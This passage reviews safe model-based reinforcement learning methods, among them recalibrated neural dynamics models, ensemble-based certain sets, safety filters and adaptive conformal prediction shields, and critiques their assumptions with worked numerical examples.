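There is no comparable proof for neural networks, and papers that use them often refer to recalibration instead. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that one can recalibrate a network's one-step predictions, citing Malik and colleagues. Ganguly and colleagues give almost the same justification, while As and colleagues point to the method of Kuleshov and colleagues. But standard recalibration corrects coverage only on average, so it can't establish a bound that holds everywhere.

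Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, say that obtaining a provably well-calibrated model is a challenging open question, especially when the data distribution changes. Their algorithm needs a region that contains the true next state, and they approximate this region with the set of mean predictions from an ensemble. Taken literally, this handful of points will almost never meet that requirement, because one of them would have to be the exact next state.

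The algorithm nevertheless had no safety violations in four runs on each of four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, while the comparison methods had many. These tasks had only two to four state variables. Luo and Ma found that in higher dimensions it was harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated enough, even on the training distribution.

Another approach is to keep the planner in regions where the model seems reliable. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, define a "certain set" by comparing the noise that an ensemble predicts with the disagreement between its members. For a single state variable, the measure is

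noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

and the state and action are in the set if this ratio is high enough. If the predicted noise has a standard deviation of 4 cm and the networks' means differ by a standard deviation of 2 cm, the ratio is 16/20, or 0.8. Inside the set, the theory assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is unbiased and that no network understates the noise. The paper's justification is that a large enough network is typically unbiased there, and that a suitable initial variance can prevent understated noise.

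This narrows the assumption but doesn't test it, because the ratio is also near 1 when all the networks make the same mistake.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that safety in the model carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout the region classed as certain. They trained a safety filter to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables, the filter reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with the other methods. Each of the ten cart-pole runs had at most one failure.

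Results like these are good evidence that the methods work, but much weaker evidence that the assumption holds, because a method can be safe with a model that is wrong in many states as long as the planner avoids those states.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) assumes from the start that the model's predicted set contains the true next state for every state and action. It then shrinks the sets using new data and a limit on how fast the dynamics can change. This avoids relying on neural network uncertainty, but the limit must hold in places the agent hasn't yet explored.

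### Adjusting the margin online

Online conformal methods accept that conditions will change and adjust the margin after every outcome. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal prediction in 2021. A simple version of the idea for the robot adds a margin q to the predicted overshoot to give a 95% upper bound, and updates it as follows:

new q = old q + η × (miss − 0.05)

where miss is 1 if the overshoot exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With η = 1 cm, a miss raises the margin by 0.95 cm and a hit lowers it by 0.05 cm.

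Adding up the updates over T steps gives

(number of misses)/T − 0.05 = (final q − initial q)/(ηT)

If physical limits keep the prediction errors, and so the margin, within a range of 50 cm, the long-run miss rate is within 0.5 percentage points of 5% after 10,000 steps. This holds even if the floor, the policy or the model changes. It also accounts for the planner's selection of actions, because the errors come from the actions the robot carried out.

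But the guarantee doesn't control when the misses happen. Suppose the margin has settled at 6.6 cm on open floor, and the robot then spends 12 steps near the boundary, where it travels 11.7 cm further than predicted on average. Each miss raises the margin by less than 1 cm, so about seven of the 12 outcomes exceed their bounds. After the robot leaves, the margin shrinks back within a few hundred steps, so with eight such approaches in 10,000 steps, it has reset before each one. Slightly fewer misses on open floor keep the overall miss rate near 5%. The independence test for runs of misses could detect this pattern.

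A larger η would help the margin catch up sooner, but it would also make the margin swing widely on open floor.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use adaptive conformal prediction in a safety shield for robots whose mass, friction and other properties vary between episodes. When the robot is close enough to a hazard, the shield works as follows:

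1. Sample several candidate actions from the policy.
2. Predict the next state for each one.
3. Subtract a margin, based on recent prediction errors, from the predicted safety distance.
4. Choose at random among the highest-scoring actions that still have a positive distance. If there are none, take the action with the highest score.

Choosing the highest scores creates a selection effect. The margin can adjust for this effect, but most of the recorded errors come from steps without this selection. In the experiments, the full check ran in only 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task.

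Kwon and colleagues prove that the average cost rate is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the allowed miss rate of the predictions and ε, between 0 and 1, accounts for steps where the shield finds no safe action. If ε is 1, the bound is 100%. The theorem also assumes that each prediction is within its margin with probability at least 1 − δ, but adaptive conformal prediction controls only the long-run rate.

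The practical results were better than the theorem might suggest. Kwon and colleagues tested two robots on four tasks, with physical properties outside the training range and more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, kept cost rates low and earned good rewards. The comparison methods had an advantage because they were given the true physical properties.

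A low average miss rate can hide an episode in which every prediction misses. Kwon and colleagues set the allowed miss rate, δ, at 2%. Over 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, that allows 1,000 misses, which could all fall in a single episode.

The robot's engineers could keep a separate margin for states near the constraint boundary and update it only there. This margin would not shrink while the robot was on open floor, and the long-run guarantee would apply to the boundary states as a group. But the guarantee is loose until the robot has taken many boundary steps. With η = 1 cm and a 50 cm range, it allows the miss rate to differ from 5% by up to 50 percentage points after 100 boundary steps. Reducing that to 0.5 points would take 10,000 boundary steps, or about a million steps in total if the robot still spent 1% of its time near the boundary.
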